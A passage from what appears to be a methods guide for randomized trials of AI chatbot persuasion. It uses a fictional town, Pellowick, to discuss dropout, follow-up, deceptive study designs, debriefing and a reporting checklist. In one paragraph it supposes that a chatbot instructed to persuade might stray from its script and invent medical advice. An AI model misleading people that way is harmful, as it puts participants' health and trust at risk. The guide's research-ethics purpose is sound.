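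The rules for all of this belong in the preregistration, the plan that a team publishes before collecting data. *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* describes a field experiment on Twitter in which the platform's security systems interfered with the researchers' messages, and failed deliveries differed between conditions. Their plan didn't say what to do about people who hadn't received the full treatment, so they reported results under several inclusion rules and said that readers shouldn't treat the analysis as preregistered. A persuasion team should define compliance in advance and have coders apply the definition without seeing the belief ratings.

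### When participants leave

Participants also drop out, which matters most when dropout differs between groups, for example if sceptical participants quit the persuasive chat while everyone in the control group finishes a pleasant chat about cooking.

Dropout after assignment varies widely, from 4.0% and 2.9% in the two petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues to much higher rates elsewhere. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, lost 29.2% of the 870 people who had passed the first attention check, including some the researchers excluded. The researchers attribute most of the loss to technical problems. Their test for differences between conditions gave p = 0.064, which they read as no evidence of a difference. A result that close to the threshold is weak reassurance, particularly with so many people missing.

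*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reported the same p-value for the difference in dropout between one of its warning conditions (11.6%) and the control group (7.9%). The researchers repeated their main analysis without that condition and got nearly the same result, which is more convincing than the dropout test alone.

The team should count dropout from the last page that all groups share, as *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* does, and report how many people left at each later stage. If the rates differ, it can calculate how much the missing people could change the result. Suppose 95% of the control group finish but only 90% of the AI group do. The team removes the highest-rating 5.3% of the control group's finishers, so that both groups have lost the same share, and recalculates the effect. It then repeats the calculation,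 removing the lowest-rating 5.3% instead. The true effect should lie between the two results, provided that the chatbot doesn't keep anyone in the study who would otherwise have left.

If ratings roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25, each removal shifts the result by about 2.8 points. A shift of that size would leave most of a 12-point effect in the moderate band but could erase a 2-point effect in the low band.

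To finish with 1,400 people per group after 5% dropout, the team has to assign about 1,474 to each, or roughly 5,900 in total.

Many more participants drop out before the follow-up. Of the 4,228 readers of an Irish news website who completed the first session in *Debriefing works*, 2,282 gave a valid email address and 1,738 (41%) came back a week later. Paid participants may be easier to keep. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, roughly two-thirds of the people in the three attitude studies (2,782) rated their attitudes again after five to ten months.

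If three-quarters of the Pellowick participants return, the team will have 1,050 per group. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 with the first rating and a standard deviation of 2 points between claims, the team could detect a remaining effect of about 2.9 points. That is useful in the moderate band, but in the low band, where the immediate effect may be only 3 points, finding no effect after a week would mean very little.

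A team that wants to measure persuasion over a longer period needs a far larger trial. In the study of expert persuaders, the effect of AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the later survey. Detecting a 1.9-point effect requires about 1,740 people per group to return for the later survey, before allowing for variation between claims.

### Deceiving people about a town

Even harmless deception has drawbacks. *Unringing the bell* points out that people can't give fully informed consent to a study that hides its purpose, and that learning the truth may leave them feeling foolish, betrayed or less trusting of science. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* argues that debriefing can't make up for the missing consent, because nobody can consent to a deception after it has happened.

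A partial answer is to ask for consent in general terms beforehand. The form can say that some information in the study may be false and that the researchers will explain which at the end. It should fully disclose the risks, length, pay and what happens to the data. But the form may put people on their guard. In the study of AI literacy, general warnings reduced the effect of AI persuasion by about 46%. A line in a consent form would probably do less, since the researchers designed those warnings to protect people. Both groups see the same form, so the comparison stays fair, but the efficacy figure will apply to people who know they might be misled.

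The chatbot can also stray from the script. If a participant mentions a bad back, for example, a model instructed to persuade might invent medical advice. The team should limit the chatbot to discussing Pellowick, check every transcript the same day, and contact anyone the chatbot misled about something real.

#### What the debriefing should contain

A vague note at the end of a survey may not be enough to undo the effects of misinformation. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, showed people misinformation about Covid-19 and measured vaccine hesitancy either before or after a standard debriefing. Hesitancy was 14.3 percentage points higher than in the control group before the debriefing and still 8.4 points higher after it. The 5.9-point drop wasn't statistically significant. The experiment was too small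 to show that the debriefing did nothing, but it does show that the debriefing didn't do enough. Standard debriefings worked more consistently for non-political myths, such as the claim that toilets flush in opposite directions in each hemisphere.

Clayton and colleagues then tested a better version, in which people read a detailed fact-check immediately after the ratings and had to click a button affirming that they knew they had seen false information. In two experiments, this improved belief accuracy by more than 2 points on a seven-point scale, while the standard version had no discernible effect. People who have just clicked "I affirm" may feel obliged to answer accordingly, and the researchers call for tests of whether the change is sincere and lasting.

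*Debriefing works* offers some reassurance about lasting effects. A week after a specific debriefing, people believed the fake stories less, and the stories' small effects on their health-related plans had disappeared. But fewer than a quarter of recent misinformation papers reported giving one.

The Pellowick team debriefs people in two steps. Right after the second rating, everyone, including the control group, reads that the claim is false and that some participants talked to a chatbot instructed to argue for it, then clicks to confirm. Because both groups read the same text, any difference between them a week later is the residual influence. The team waits until after the follow-up to reveal that Pellowick doesn't exist, because people who knew this would find the final question absurd.

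The ethics board has to approve the delay. The American Psychological Association's code, which *Honesty in Human Subject Research* quotes, asks researchers to explain a deception as early as feasible and no later than the end of data collection. Believing in a nonexistent market town for a week is very unlikely to harm anyone, but people who skip the follow-up must still get the full explanation.

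The code also lets participants withdraw their data once they know about the deception. The team should report withdrawals by group, since people who believed the false claim may be more likely to withdraw.

### Reporting checklist

- **Claims:** the full text of every claim, how the team wrote and sampled them, and their plausibility ratings.
- **Model:** the exact version, settings and instructions, and whether anything changed during the trial.
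- **Comparison:** what the control group did and for how long.
- **Plan:** the preregistration, the assumptions behind the sample size and any departures from the plan.
- **People:** the numbers assigned, treated, lost at each stage and analysed in each group.
- **Main result:** the effect for everyone assigned, in points, with a confidence interval that allows for variation between claims.
- **Other results:** the effect in compliant conversations, for each claim and at follow-up.
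- **Ethics:** what participants knew beforehand, the text of the debriefing and how well it worked.
- **Scope:** the people, claims and setting that the result applies to.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a template for stating a result without exaggeration. For Pellowick, the completed template might read: "Among UK adults, assignment to a ten-minute chat with this model raised belief in moderately plausible invented claims by 11 points (95% CI 9 to 13), compared with a chat about cooking. We measured belief immediately afterwards and don't know whether the result holds for real myths."

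### Warning signs

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) had only 53 participants, and 47 at follow-up. The researchers had planned for an effect of half a standard deviation, which they called large and which would be 12.5 points on the Pellowick scale. A trial this small will usually miss a modest effect, and will tend to overestimate any it detects.

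With 56 people per claim in each group, the measured effect for a single Pellowick claim has a standard error of about 3.8 points. Even if the chatbot were equally persuasive on all 25 claims in a band, the largest measured effect would exceed the average by about 7 points through luck alone.

A replication that reuses the same claims can show that the first result wasn't due to chance in who took part, but it will repeat any quirk of those claims. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends drawing new stimuli as well as new people, and often using more stimuli than the original study did.

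A finding of "no effect" is hard to interpret without a confidence interval. A trial that finds a change of 1 point, with an interval from −6 to 8, hasn't shown that a model is safe. If all the claims tested were absurd, even a narrow interval around zero provides little evidence about the claims a propagandist would choose.
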